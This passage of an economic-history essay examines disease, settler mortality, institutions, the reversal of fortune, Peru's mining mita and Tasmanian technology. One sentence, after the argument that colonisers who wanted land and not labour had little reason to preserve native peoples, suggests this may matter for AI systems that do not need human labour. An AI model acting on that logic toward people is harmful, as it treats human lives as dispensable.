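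Disease had therefore made conquering Africa deadlier for Europeans, but not impossible. For centuries few European governments thought the interior was worth so many lives. Quinine then reduced the deaths just as rivalry gave these governments more reason to seek territory. Africans were as resistant to malaria in 1890 as in 1790, but this no longer did much to protect their independence. Diamond's geographic causes can help explain why disease was a barrier, but not why Europeans overcame it when they did.

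### The tsetse fly

Another African disease may have weakened African states long before Europeans came. The tsetse fly, which lives only in Africa, carries a parasite that causes sleeping sickness in people and kills livestock. Alsan (2015), in *The Effect of the TseTse Fly on African Development*, tested whether the fly had held back farming and, with it, the growth of states.

Nobody had mapped the tsetse fly before colonial rule, so Alsan used climate to estimate where it could have thrived, and compared the result with ethnographic records of how African peoples had lived. Peoples in areas that suited the fly were less likely to keep domestic animals, use ploughs or have a centralised government, and they lived at lower densities. The same climates were not associated with these differences in tropical regions outside Africa, where there are no tsetse flies. Heat and humidity alone are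 therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, though tropical Africa differs from other tropical regions in other ways too.

Alsan's findings support Diamond's link from livestock to dense populations and states. They also suggest that the tsetse fly, and not only the continent's north-south length, may have slowed the spread of cattle through Africa. But livestock cannot be essential to a state, because the Aztecs built an empire without ploughs or draught animals, and Benin and Asante grew powerful in forests where tsetse flies were common.

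The fly hindered invaders too. It killed their horses and oxen, so European expeditions in much of tropical Africa depended on African porters, whom they hired or forced to work.

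## European death rates and the wealth of former colonies

In 2001 Acemoglu and colleagues used the soldiers' death rates that Curtin had collected from army records to study why some former colonies are poor. They argued that the places where Europeans died fastest are poor today because Europeans governed them differently from the places where they could safely settle. If this is right, malaria and yellow fever lowered African incomes partly by shaping laws and governments, and the effect outlasted the colonies. The study is probably the best-known statistical evidence that institutions make countries rich or poor. It measures only how rich a territory is now, so it doesn't show what happened to the people colonised there.

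### From death rates to incomes

The argument runs through four steps:

settler mortality → European settlement → early institutions → present institutions → present income

Europeans knew roughly which colonies were deadly to them. British and French newspapers reported death rates in the colonies, and the Pilgrims chose North America over Guiana because Guiana was so unhealthy. Where many Europeans settled, they demanded the rights they had at home. The early settlers in Australia, most of them former convicts, campaigned for jury trials, elections and freedom from arbitrary arrest until the British government gave way. A few officials ran the colonies where few Europeans could live, and they ran them for revenue. By one estimate that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, taxes in the Belgian Congo took nearly 60 percent of Africans' income in the 1920s and 1930s.

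Independence did not necessarily change these rules. Courts and checks on government are expensive to create, so a new ruler who inherits a system for extracting revenue may prefer to use it. The smaller the ruling group, the more each member gains from it. In Guatemala, forced labour on coffee estates lasted until 1945, more than a century after Spanish rule ended. In the settler colonies, many people had invested on the assumption that the law would protect their property, so they had reason to defend that protection.

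The study covers 64 former colonies. It measures present institutions with a score from 0 to 10 for how safe a foreign investor's property is from government seizure, averaged over 1985 to 1995. The table divides the countries into four groups by death rate. The income column converts the paper's average log incomes into dollars, adjusted for local prices.

| Deaths per 1,000 Europeans a year | Countries | European share of population, 1900 | Limits on rulers, 1900 (1–7) | Limits on rulers at independence (1–7) | Protection of property (0–10) | Typical income, 1995 |
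|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65.4 | 14 | 32% | 3.7 | 4.8 | 7.9 | $7,300 |
| 65.4 to 78.1 | 18 | 26% | 3.4 | 2.4 | 6.5 | $4,400 |
| 78.1 to 280 | 17 | 8% | 1.1 | 3.1 | 6.0 | $2,300 |
| 280 or more | 15 | 0.5% | 1.0 | 3.4 | 5.9 | $1,300 |

Most of the columns fall as the argument predicts, but the evidence on early institutions is weaker than it looks. Acemoglu and colleagues gave the lowest possible score for 1900 to every country that was still a colony then. *Revisiting the effect of colonial institutions on comparative economic development* (Assenova and Regele, 2017) counts 43 such countries and finds that death rates no longer predict early institutions once those scores are changed. The scores at independence avoid this problem, but they do not fall steadily as death rates rise. The deadliest colonies started out with more limits on their rulers than the second-healthiest group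 did. That comparison is also flawed because it mixes periods, since most of Latin America became independent in the 1820s and most of Africa around 1960. Acemoglu and colleagues' main estimate relates death rates directly to present institutions, so it does not depend on either set of scores.

### How an instrument works

Countries that protect property are richer, but that alone does not show that protecting property made them rich. Rich countries can afford better courts. A third factor, such as climate or schooling, may improve both incomes and institutions. The people who score institutions may also give higher marks to countries they know are rich.

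An instrument is a way around these problems. Suppose we want to know whether tutoring raises exam marks, but ambitious families buy more of it. A school then gives out vouchers for free tutoring by lottery. On average, winners take ten more hours of tutoring than losers and score five marks higher. Since the two groups differ only by luck, each hour of tutoring appears to add half a mark. The lottery is the instrument, and it must change how much tutoring people get and affect marks in no other way. The second requirement is called the exclusion condition. If families could also spend the vouchers on books, this condition would fail, and we would attribute the effect of the books to tutoring.

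In the 2001 study, the death rate takes the place of the lottery and institutions take the place of tutoring. The two equations are:

log yᵢ = μ + αRᵢ + Xᵢ′γ + εᵢ

Rᵢ = ζ + β log Mᵢ + Xᵢ′δ + vᵢ

Here yᵢ is income per person in country i, Rᵢ is its score for protecting property, and Mᵢ is the death rate of Europeans there. Xᵢ stands for any control variables, such as latitude. The terms εᵢ and vᵢ contain everything left out, and μ and ζ are constants. The quantity to estimate is α, the effect of institutions on income. The exclusion condition is that the death rate does not appear in the first equation and is uncorrelated with εᵢ. This means that, after controlling for Xᵢ, deaths among European soldiers two centuries ago can be related to income today only through institutions.

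An ordinary regression of income on institutions gives an α of 0.52, which means a country scoring one point higher is about 68 percent richer. The second equation, known as the first stage, gives a β of −0.61, and death rates account for 27 percent of the variation in institutions. With death rates as the instrument, α rises to 0.94, so one extra point makes a country more than two and a half times as rich. The standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, is 0.16.

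The instrumented figure is a ratio of two coefficients, as in the tutoring example. Johnson (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, reports that income in 1995 falls by 0.57 log points for each log-point increase in mortality. Dividing −0.57 by the first-stage coefficient of −0.61 gives 0.93, almost exactly the study's estimate.

Suppose one colony had twice the death rate of another. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the deadlier colony's score should be lower by 0.61 × 0.693, or about 0.42 points. Its income should then be lower by 0.94 × 0.42, or about 0.40 log points, which is about a third lower (e^(−0.40) ≈ 0.67).

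Chile scored about 2.2 points higher than Nigeria, which by this estimate should make it roughly eight times as rich. In 1995 it was more than twelve times as rich. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the eightfold prediction as an upper bound, because some of the difference between the two scores may be measurement error.

### Why the instrumented estimate is so large

The increase from 0.52 to 0.94 is odd. If wealth improves institutions, or if scorers favour rich countries, the ordinary estimate should be too high, and a good instrument should lower it.

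Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two estimates to errors in the scores. Random error in a measure weakens its observed connection with anything else, which pulls an ordinary estimate towards zero. If error explained the whole gap, only about 55 percent of the variation in the scores (0.52 divided by 0.94) would reflect real differences in institutions. To check, they used a separate index of the limits on rulers to correct for the errors and got 0.87, so error could be large enough to explain most of the gap. But this correction does not remove the effect of wealth on institutions, which should have made 0.87 too high. The 0.94 estimate is meant to avoid both problems, so it should be lower than 0.87, yet it is slightly higher. The difference is well within the margin of error and proves little, but it makes the check less reassuring.

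In *Contemporary Governance & Contemporary Prosperity & Past Settler Colonialism & Its Ilk* (April 2026), the economist Brad DeLong presented the result as a choice between two uncomfortable conclusions. Either prosperity makes government much worse, which contradicts most of history and political science, or death rates from centuries ago measure modern institutions better than experts who can observe them. He thinks the method hides this choice because researchers using it never have to say how the whole system works.

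The second option has some merit. Present income depends on a long history of investment, and a score for ten years at the end of the twentieth century is a crude summary of the rules under which people invested. Old death rates might follow that history more closely. But they might also follow other things that made countries poor, and the estimated effect of institutions would then include the effects of those things too. This possibility worries most of the study's critics more than either of DeLong's options.

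### Whether the death rates are good enough

The economist David Albouy made the most detailed criticism of the data in *An Investigation of the Settler Mortality Data* (2008) and in a 2012 comment in the *American Economic Review*. He found that only 28 of the 64 countries had death rates from within their own borders. Acemoglu and colleagues had given the other 36 the rates of countries they thought had similar diseases.

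Some of these choices are hard to defend. The study applied three different rates from French campaigns in western Mali to seven countries. It gave Mali a rate of 2,940 deaths per 1,000 a year, because yellow fever had killed 49 percent of one force in two months and the study multiplied this by six to get an annual rate. It gave Niger 400, from a later campaign. It gave Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda 280, from a still later one, though Angola and Uganda are thousands of kilometres away. For Hong Kong, it used 14.9, the rate in a British force that fought near Beijing in the summer of 1860, even though British soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in the 1840s had died at 285 per 1,000.

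The death rates for sixteen Latin American countries are based on nineteen deaths among Catholic bishops. Bishops lived more comfortably than soldiers, so Acemoglu and colleagues multiplied the bishops' death rates by 4.25 to match the rate among French troops fighting in Mexico. Albouy thought this multiplier was far too high, since the bishops' own records suggest that Latin America was not much deadlier than Europe.

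He also objected that the study mixed death rates for soldiers in barracks with rates for soldiers on campaign, who had worse water, food and shelter. Algeria's rate of 78.2 dates from the French conquest, while nearby Malta's peacetime rate was 16.3. Random mistakes would only blur the result, but the study used campaign rates more often for countries that are now poor and insecure, which creates a false link between high death rates and bad institutions.

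When Albouy dropped the 36 borrowed rates, the first stage became much weaker. It almost vanished when he also allowed for rates that came from soldiers on campaign and the few that came from African labourers. The final estimate is divided by the first stage, so it is nearly meaningless if the first stage might be zero. Many of his ranges for the effect of institutions were infinitely wide.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, conceded that some of the African rates were too high. They capped every rate at 250 per 1,000, the army statistician Tulloch's average for West Africa. The first-stage coefficient then strengthened from −0.61 to −0.94, and they report that the relationship held even with only Albouy's 28 countries. They added that his results for those countries depended heavily on the Gambia, which combines a very high death rate with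 an unusually good score for protecting property. In their published 2012 reply, they also accused him of being inconsistent about what counted as a campaign.

The researchers also tried other sources for Latin America. British sailors on the South American station died at a rate of 7.7 per 1,000, which the researchers converted into about 15 per 1,000 for soldiers. Life insurers charged those sailors the same extra premium as for Mauritius, where the army's death rate was 30.5 per 1,000. Peru's estimated death rate is therefore 71 per 1,000 based on bishops' deaths, 15 based on sailors' deaths and about 30 based on insurance premiums. The main result held with all three, though the estimates based on sailors became very imprecise once the researchers allowed for differences between continents.

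Dropping more than half the countries is a drastic correction. West Africa was clearly deadlier for Europeans than India, and India was deadlier than New Zealand. Much of the result depends on that broad ranking. But the cap used to defend the result gives the same death rate to all fifteen countries in the deadliest group, all of them African, so the instrument can no longer explain any differences among them. It comes closer to dividing the world into a few large regions, which differ in many ways besides the health of European soldiers. Neighbouring countries also tend to resemble one another, so the 64 countries provide less evidence than 64 independent cases would.

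The uncertainty about Peru also matters because, if Peru was about as healthy for Europeans as the United States, disease cannot explain why the two countries' institutions differed. Acemoglu and colleagues say only that death rates were one influence among several, and note that the Spanish Crown restricted migration to its colonies, partly to keep control of them.

### Other routes from disease to income

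Even with perfectly accurate death rates, the study's method would not work if the exclusion condition failed. The obvious concern is that the diseases that killed Europeans may still keep people poor. Jeffrey Sachs and John McArthur raised this objection in a 2001 comment on a draft of the study. They accepted that institutions mattered but found that health and geography did too.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply that adults who grew up with malaria resist it, so the disease should have little effect on how well they work. They also think malaria persists because of poverty and bad government, since richer places such as Queensland got rid of it. When they controlled for the share of people living with malaria in 1994, the estimated effect of institutions fell from 0.94 to 0.69, and malaria had no statistically significant effect. They say McArthur and Sachs got a different answer because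 they included Britain and France, which were never colonies of this kind.

The malaria estimate was not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence against an effect. The estimate was −0.57, which would make a wholly malarial country about 43 percent poorer than a malaria-free one, and the margin of error included both no effect and a far larger one. Malaria could also affect the incomes of adults who survive it, since they may have missed school as children or lost children of their own. A better reply uses yellow fever. When Acemoglu and colleagues replaced death rates with a record of which countries had ever had yellow fever epidemics, the estimated effect of institutions was 0.91. Yellow fever today can hardly explain that result, because medicine has largely eliminated the disease. But the mosquitoes that carry it live in hot countries, so the replacement does not rule out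 other effects of a hot climate.

Assenova and Regele found that, among former colonies, each extra degree Celsius goes with about 30 more European deaths per 1,000 and about 12 percent less income. They also found that death rates do not predict institutions within any one continent. Acemoglu and colleagues had already controlled for temperature and humidity, and still got an estimate of 0.84. They had also compared each country only with others on its own continent, pooling the results across continents, and found a weaker but still visible link between death rates and institutions. Splitting 64 countries into separate continents leaves few in each, so a real link could easily be missed. But Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the link is weak within Africa, the continent they most need to explain.

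Disease could also have affected Africa before European rule. Alsan's study of the tsetse fly suggests that one livestock disease held back farming and centralised states for centuries. If the same regions were also unhealthy for European soldiers, part of the effect attributed to colonial rule using this instrument may come from conditions that existed earlier.

Acemoglu and colleagues tested for such hidden routes by using another instrument for institutions and checking whether death rates still had a separate effect on income. They call the effects they found small and insignificant. In one version of the test, however, the direct effect was −0.25, over two-fifths of the whole connection between death rates and income, and the estimated effect of institutions fell to 0.45. The test is too imprecise to rule out a large hidden route, though it does not show that one exists.

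Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004), in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, proposed that death rates also affected incomes through education, because settlers took their skills with them and built schools for their children. This would violate the exclusion condition, which requires death rates to affect incomes only through institutions. In their view, education and growth come first, and better political institutions often follow.

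In his Nobel lecture, Johnson replies that the best-educated Europeans did not go to the colonies that became rich. Well-schooled officials and merchants ran British India and the slave trade, while many early settlers in North America and Australia could barely read. Mass schooling came later, in his view because settlers had the political power to demand it. This is a good reply to the idea that settlers succeeded because they were unusually learned, but the education theory does not need learned settlers. Even modestly schooled settlers could raise a colony's average schooling where they became the majority. A few thousand educated officials hardly changed the average among India's hundreds of millions.

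The statistics do not show which of the two theories is right. When Acemoglu and colleagues controlled for the share of people of European descent, that share had no significant effect, but the margin of error was so wide that an all-European population might have been four times as rich as one with no Europeans, or much poorer. Law and schooling also arrived together in the settler colonies, and a single instrument cannot separate two causes that it affects in the same way.

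Glaeser and colleagues also doubt that scores like these measure institutions. A dictator who chooses not to seize property can earn a high score even if no law or parliament restrains him. In the 2001 data, Singapore, which one party had governed since before independence, scores 9.32, the same as Australia. Acemoglu and colleagues partly accept the point, calling institutions a "black box" in their analysis. Their estimate might show that secure property makes a country richer, but it doesn't show which laws would make property secure.

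### The newer estimates and a survey of experts

Johnson's lecture repeats the analysis with income in 2023 and institutions from 2010 to 2020. It uses the capped death rates, insurance-based figures for parts of South America, and a new score that combines corruption, law and order, and the quality of the civil service. Each extra point on this six-point scale raises income by about 1.03 log points, with a plausible range of 0.80 to 1.32. The first stage is stronger than it was for 1995. The pattern Acemoglu and colleagues found therefore extends beyond the 1990s, but reusing the same countries and similar death rates cannot resolve doubts about the exclusion condition.

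One of Johnson's results contradicts the original study. In 2001 Acemoglu and colleagues found that African countries were not significantly poorer than others with similar institutions, and concluded that institutions, rather than geography or culture, explained most of Africa's poverty. In Johnson's estimates for 2023, an African country is about 58 percent poorer than a country in the Americas with equally good institutions, a difference far too large to be chance. The two studies measure institutions differently, which may account for some of the change, but in the newer estimates institutions leave much of Africa's poverty unexplained.

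Economists remain divided about the original evidence. Buchner, Rose and colleagues (*Seeking Scientific Consensus*, 2026) surveyed 352 experts, most of whom had cited the 2001 study or the exchange with Albouy. After reading neutral summaries of both sides, 51 percent leaned towards Albouy, 38 percent towards Acemoglu and colleagues, and 11 percent towards neither. On a scale from −10 to +10, where +10 meant full agreement with Albouy, the average was 0.76. The experts agreed very strongly that institutions matter for development, but differed widely on whether the 2001 study had shown it.

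Only about a tenth of the researchers whom Buchner and colleagues contacted through citations took part, and critics may have been more willing to answer. Respondents tended to side with whichever paper they already knew, Albouy's comment or the reply to it. The survey was in the spring of 2024, months before the Nobel prize, so the award cannot have influenced the answers. The presentation speech that December credited the laureates with "solid evidence for a causal effect" of institutions on prosperity, a stronger claim than many of the experts would have made. However, the survey asked about the dispute over death rates, and someone could accept the death rates and still doubt the exclusion condition.

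### Whose income the study measures

New Zealand and Australia have the lowest European death rates in the 2001 data, at 8.55 per 1,000, little more than half the rate among British troops in Britain. The study treats these low rates as an advantage because they led to settlement, secure property and high incomes. But the settlers also took land from Māori and Aboriginal Australians.

The scores for institutions measure how safe foreign investors' property was in the late twentieth century, so they leave out that loss, and Australia gets nearly full marks. Johnson acknowledges that Europeans built more inclusive institutions in healthy places "for themselves, not for local people", who typically fared no better there than under openly extractive rule. The label "inclusive" can mislead even for later periods. One of the indexes in his lecture rates the United States among the world's most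 inclusive countries from 1900 onwards, though southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s.

Settlers also used their influence against other people in the same colony or empire. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that British farm policy held down cocoa prices for African farmers in Ghana but supported cereal prices in Kenya, where many commercial farmers were European. European soldiers died at about the same rate in South Africa as in the United States, and in 1995 South Africa had a higher average income than almost every other African country in the study. That average combines white and Black South Africans, whose incomes were extremely unequal after decades of apartheid.

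The link between institutions and income holds even without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where settlers replaced the inhabitants. Excluding these countries raises the estimate from 0.94 to 1.28 but makes it less precise. In most of the remaining countries, the majority descend at least partly from people whom Europeans colonised or enslaved, so average income is some indication of how those descendants live, though it doesn't measure how many people died or lost their land during colonisation.

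## The reversal of fortune and the Potosí labour draft

Where Europeans settled depended partly on disease and partly on how many people already lived there. In their 2002 article on the "reversal of fortune", Acemoglu and colleagues argued that Europeans taxed large native populations and forced them to work, but settled in large numbers where few people lived. If so, the most prosperous places of 1500 received the worst rules, which could explain why many of them are poor now.

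### How large the reversal is

Nobody measured incomes in 1500, so the researchers used two substitutes. For 41 former colonies, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa, they estimated the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000. Large towns need farmers who produce a surplus and a way to transport it. For 91 former colonies, they estimated the number of people per square kilometre of arable land.

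Colonies that scored higher on either measure in 1500 tend to be poorer now. Places where the share of people living in towns was 10 percentage points lower in 1500 had about twice the income per person in 1995. In 1500, about 9 percent of people in what is now Guatemala lived in towns, and nobody did in what is now Uruguay. From that difference, the researchers estimate that Guatemala was then about 42 percent richer. By 1995, Uruguay was about twice as rich as Guatemala.

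Population density shows a similar pattern. Places that had 10 percent more people per square kilometre have about 4 percent less income today. Bolivia, the article's example, was seven times as densely settled as Argentina. Acemoglu and colleagues say this predicts that Argentina would be three times as rich as Bolivia, close to the real gap, but their coefficient of −0.38 gives a ratio of only about 2.1 (7^0.38).

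The pattern is loose, with urbanisation in 1500 accounting for 19 percent of the variation in modern incomes and population density for 34 percent. Without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the estimated effect of urbanisation shrinks by two-fifths and is barely distinguishable from chance, though the effect of density hardly changes. *The Reversal of Fortune Thesis Reconsidered* (2010) challenges both measures. With a different set of urban estimates covering more places, the correlation between urbanisation and modern income became positive, though not statistically significant. The paper also argues that the density figures do not properly measure how many people lived on arable land. Mexico was richer than Canada in 1500 and is poorer now, but it is less certain that the reversal is a general rule among colonies.

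### Why it counts against fixed geography

Mexico's climate cannot by itself explain both why it was rich in 1500 and why it is poor today. Acemoglu and colleagues found that latitude, temperature, humidity, coal and access to the sea did not account for the reversal. They also found no reversal among countries that Europeans never colonised, where the places that were more urban in 1500 are generally richer today. This suggests that colonisation contributed to the reversal.

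New technology can change the value of a fixed feature of the land. The heavy plough, for example, helped farmers in temperate countries more than those in the tropics. But European farming methods had reached North America well before the reversal, which happened mainly between 1750 and 1850, as industry grew. In 1750 India still made more industrial goods per person than the future United States. Between 1840 and 1900, American farm output per person rose by about 30 percent, while manufacturing output per person more than quadrupled.

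The timing also makes plunder and epidemics unlikely direct causes, because both should have impoverished Mexico and Peru soon after the conquest. Acemoglu and colleagues think extractive rules did much more economic harm once growth depended on many people investing in new technology.

Trade could also explain the timing of the reversal. Joe Francis argues in *The 'Reversal of Fortune'* (Capital as Power, 2021) that nineteenth-century globalisation favoured countries with land to spare. When farm exports began to fetch better prices, Australia could bring new land into production, but Egypt had little left. This explanation is hard to separate from the institutional one, because thinly populated colonies usually had both spare land and settler governments. Australian farmers could use the new land only because settlers had taken it from Aboriginal people.

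### Taxing people or replacing them

The first Spanish settlement at Buenos Aires shows how the mechanism could work. A large expedition founded the town in 1536. The people nearby were few and did not live in fixed villages, and the Spaniards could not enslave enough of them to grow their food. The starving colonists retreated upriver to Asunción, in present-day Paraguay, and enslaved people from the denser, more settled population there. Spaniards colonised Argentina later, with more settlers and little forced labour.

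Densely populated societies often had tax or tribute systems that a conqueror could take over. In thinly populated places, Europeans could settle in large numbers, and they had to live under the rules they made. Officials in extractive colonies sometimes discouraged settlers, who might have interfered with their control of native labour.

The Caribbean fits this pattern less well. Its islands had dense populations in 1500, but most of the inhabitants soon died, and planters brought in enslaved Africans to grow sugar. Extractive rules therefore did not require a large native population if colonisers could import people to exploit.

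### Places and peoples

Most Australians today are not descended from the people who lived in Australia in 1500. *Persistence of Fortune* (Chanda, Cook and Putterman, 2014) therefore used data on where the ancestors of each country's present population had lived. If four-fifths of a country's ancestors came from places where 10 percent of people lived in towns, and the rest came from places with no towns, its score for 1500 would be 8 percent, even if the country itself had no towns then.

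Chanda and colleagues confirmed the reversal for territories using the original measures. But when they followed ancestry instead, countries whose people descend from more developed societies tended to be richer today. This pattern was at least as strong with three other measures of early development: how long ago people began farming, how long they had lived under states, and what technology they had in 1500. With these measures, the reversal for territories did not hold. In their 2013 working paper, the ancestry pattern remained when they excluded the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

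Ancestry is part of the mechanism Acemoglu and colleagues propose, because Europeans moved to thinly populated places and changed both the ancestry of the population and the laws. The economics blog EconLog (2016) was therefore not quite right to call ancestry a "mighty confounding variable" that the original study had omitted. The ancestry results do raise the possibility that settlers brought something besides laws that made these places rich. Chanda and colleagues think their results support Glaeser and colleagues, who emphasised education. But the descendants of Europeans might also be richer because their ancestors wrote laws in their own favour, and national averages cannot show which explanation is right.

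The averages also do not show how each group fares within a country. The ancestry of Black Americans affects the score of the United States as a whole, but the data leave out the fact that Black Americans earn less than white Americans.

Local geography seems to have lasting effects even where national rankings changed. Places in the Americas that had many people before Columbus often have major cities today, as LSE Business Review's *The population centres that Columbus found in 1492 persist as major cities* (2017) reports. Mexico City, for example, stands on the ruins of Tenochtitlan. This persistence is compatible with a reversal between countries because a good site can attract people for centuries, even under bad national laws.

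### What five centuries leave out in Africa

Austin (2008), in *The 'reversal of fortune' thesis and the compression of history*, objects that comparing 1500 with 1995 combines different periods and different kinds of colony. He thinks that the slave trades greatly deepened African poverty, but that labour in much of Africa was already relatively unproductive, which helped make those trades possible. European rule over most of the continent came centuries after those trades began.

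Acemoglu and colleagues say that relatively dense populations in Africa gave slave traders an opportunity. Yet Austin's *African Economic Development and Colonial Legacies* describes sub-Saharan Africa as having abundant land and too few workers as late as 1900. The slave trade may partly explain this shortage, but scarce labour fits poorly with a theory in which abundant labour attracted exploitation.

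Austin also objects that colonial governments in Africa wanted different things. Where few Europeans farmed, officials depended on African producers for exports and taxes, so they had reason to support African businesses. African farmers on the Gold Coast, for example, built the world's largest cocoa industry by the 1910s. Settler colonies such as Kenya more often took African land and kept African farmers from competing with settlers.

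Robinson and Leander Heldring later used a similar division, in an abstract posted by the economist Chris Blattman. They sort colonies into three groups: those that inherited a centralised African state, settler colonies, and the rest. They conclude that colonialism probably harmed African development in all three. The original reversal finding could not show this, because it compares former colonies with one another, not with what would have happened without colonial rule.

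### Where Diamond agrees

Diamond accepts much of the explanation for the reversal. In his 2012 review of *Why Nations Fail* for The New York Review of Books, he describes how Europeans introduced forced labour in densely populated Peru, Indonesia and India, while settlers in Costa Rica and Australia had to do the work themselves and developed rules that rewarded work. He even complains that the book's chapter on the subject leaves out Acemoglu and Robinson's own findings about disease.

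Diamond, however, argues that geography still has its own effect. The temperate countries at the northern and southern ends of the Americas are on average five times richer than almost all the tropical mainland countries between them. Argentina has a long history of bad government but is richer than most of its tropical neighbours. Diamond also blames transport costs, since moving a ton of cargo costs about seven times as much by land as by sea. These facts suggest that institutions are not the only cause, but temperate countries also attracted more European settlers, so the effects of climate and institutions are hard to separate.

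Acemoglu and Robinson answered in The New York Review of Books that geography had stayed the same while fortunes had changed. This is a good argument against the idea that a permanent tropical handicap decides which countries are rich. It is weaker against Diamond's claim about early farming and long experience of government, because Europeans took the results of that history with them when they moved. The ancestry findings fit that claim well but do not show whether the lasting advantage came from skills, government, wealth or the power to take other people's land.

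### The men sent to Potosí

Comparisons between whole countries leave too many differences uncontrolled. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell, 2010) instead compares neighbouring districts of Peru that Spanish officials had treated differently. Beginning in 1573, the mita required more than 200 native communities to send one-seventh of their adult men at a time to the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Some men travelled 1,000 kilometres each way, for wages well below what they needed to live on. The draft lasted until 1812.

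The Spaniards took the name of the mining draft from Inca labour service, which had covered a far larger area. The Crown introduced the draft because epidemics had made workers scarce and raised wages. Officials chose highland districts near the mines because they believed only highlanders could survive heavy work above 4,000 metres.

Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where climate and population change abruptly, so Dell studied only a stretch in southern Peru where districts on either side had similar elevations and shares of Indigenous people. In 1572, just before the draft began, officials had set each district's tribute according to what they thought it could pay. Dell compared these rates across the stretch and found no significant difference. Mita districts had slightly gentler slopes, which should if anything have helped their farmers.

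Dell then estimated a regression of this form:

c = α + γM + X′β + f(location) + φ + ε

Here c is a measure of living standards, and M is 1 in a district subject to the mita and 0 elsewhere. X includes elevation, slope and, when c measures household spending, the make-up of the household. The function f accounts for gradual changes in living standards across the map, φ adjusts for which of four stretches of boundary is nearest, and ε contains everything else. The coefficient γ is the sudden change in living standards at the boundary, which is the estimated effect of the mita. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else important changes abruptly at the boundary.

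Household consumption in 2001 was about 25 percent lower on the mita side of the boundary. Within 50 kilometres of the boundary, Dell's three main models give coefficients from −0.22 to −0.33, which means consumption was 20 to 28 percent lower. The estimate from the model that allowed the most flexible pattern across the map was too imprecise to rule out chance, partly because the survey covered only 52 districts in that area.

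Stronger evidence comes from the heights of about 100,000 schoolchildren in 185 districts. The mita raised the share of children with stunted growth by around 6 percentage points, in a region where the average was 40 percent. Dell counted children as stunted if their height was more than two standard deviations below the international median for their age.

Migration is the main difficulty. People fled the draft, and in 1689 about 52 percent of people in the exempt districts with records had ancestors whom the Spaniards had assigned elsewhere, compared with 35 percent in the mita districts. If the strongest or most skilled people left and passed on their advantages, their migration could explain some of today's gap. Dell could not test this with the surviving records. Recent migration seems to matter less. When she removed the best-off 4.8 percent of the exempt sample to allow for people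 moving in, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

### Why the gap lasted

Land ownership is Dell's main explanation. Haciendas, large estates with workers attached to them, developed mostly outside the mita area. Hacienda owners did not want to give up workers for the mines, so the Crown discouraged new estates in mita districts and protected communal land. By one of Dell's estimates, a mita district had about 13 fewer haciendas in 1689 than it would have had without the draft.

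The estate owners later used their political connections to get roads built. The government broke up the haciendas in the 1970s, but small farmers can still use those roads to reach markets. Mita districts have poorer road connections and more subsistence farming, and their people historically had less schooling. Soon after the draft ended, Peru abolished communal land ownership without giving peasants titles they could enforce. Outsiders confiscated much of the peasants' land, and rebellions and cattle theft followed.

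Dell compares people whom the state forced into the mines with people who often worked under a landlord's control. Her estimate therefore does not show that haciendas were good institutions, or how either group would have done with secure farms of their own. The study is good evidence that a colonial labour system can have effects for centuries, and it shows that "extractive" covers arrangements with quite different results.

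### When conquerors wanted labour and when they wanted land

The mita gave Spanish officials a reason to keep native communities alive. The officials knew that earlier mining had helped destroy the population of the Caribbean islands, and they limited the draft partly to avoid repeating this in Peru. Communal land helped feed miners whom the Crown underpaid. The state therefore gave the communities it exploited some protection, but only while it wanted their labour.

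Where colonisers wanted land and had other workers, they had less reason to keep the inhabitants there. This was only a tendency. Spaniards worked many of the Taíno to death even though they needed their labour, and settlers in South Africa took African land and then used African labour on it. But whether colonisers needed native labour helps explain why native people remained a large part of Peru's population and became a small minority in the United States. It may also matter for AI systems that do not need human labour.

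In the United States, rules that gave settlers broad rights also helped them take Native land. Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, when most states already let white men vote without owning land. Claudio Saunt's *Unworthy Republic* (2020) describes the campaign that followed to expel some 80,000 Native Americans from the East. The Cherokee had a written constitution, a newspaper and settled farms, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia gave their land to its white citizens by lottery anyway. In 1838 federal troops began forcing out those who remained, and several thousand Cherokee died during the removal.

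Across the Deep South, planters brought enslaved Black workers to grow cotton on land taken from Native peoples. They treated the two groups differently because they wanted Black people's labour and Native peoples' land.

Private property could itself be used to dispossess people. The Dawes Act of 1887 divided many reservations into individual farms and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy.

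## Tasmania: population size and the growth or loss of technology

Colonial rules can explain much of what happened after a conquest, but not why the two sides had such different technology when they met. Diamond's answer starts with crops and livestock, but these cannot explain why mainland Australians had many more kinds of tools than Tasmanians, because nobody farmed in Tasmania or the nearest parts of the mainland before the British came. Some economists and anthropologists think this difference came from the number of people who could learn from one another.

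### What disappeared after the seas rose

People walked to Tasmania about 40,000 years ago, when sea levels were lower and dry land connected it to mainland Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, melting ice raised the sea and created Bass Strait, now about 200 kilometres wide. Tasmanians then had no known contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, uses an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when the Europeans arrived, but nineteenth-century guesses ranged from about 2,000 to 20,000.

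Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Men hunted with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and stones. Mainland Australians had nearly all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. People on the southern mainland wore possum-skin cloaks, while Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease or ochre on their bodies.

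Tasmanians may never have had some of these things, but they did once make bone tools. The oldest are at least 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers about 7,000 years old, and fifteen for every bone tool in layers about 4,000 years old. By most accounts, bone tools disappear from the record between 4,000 and 3,000 years ago.

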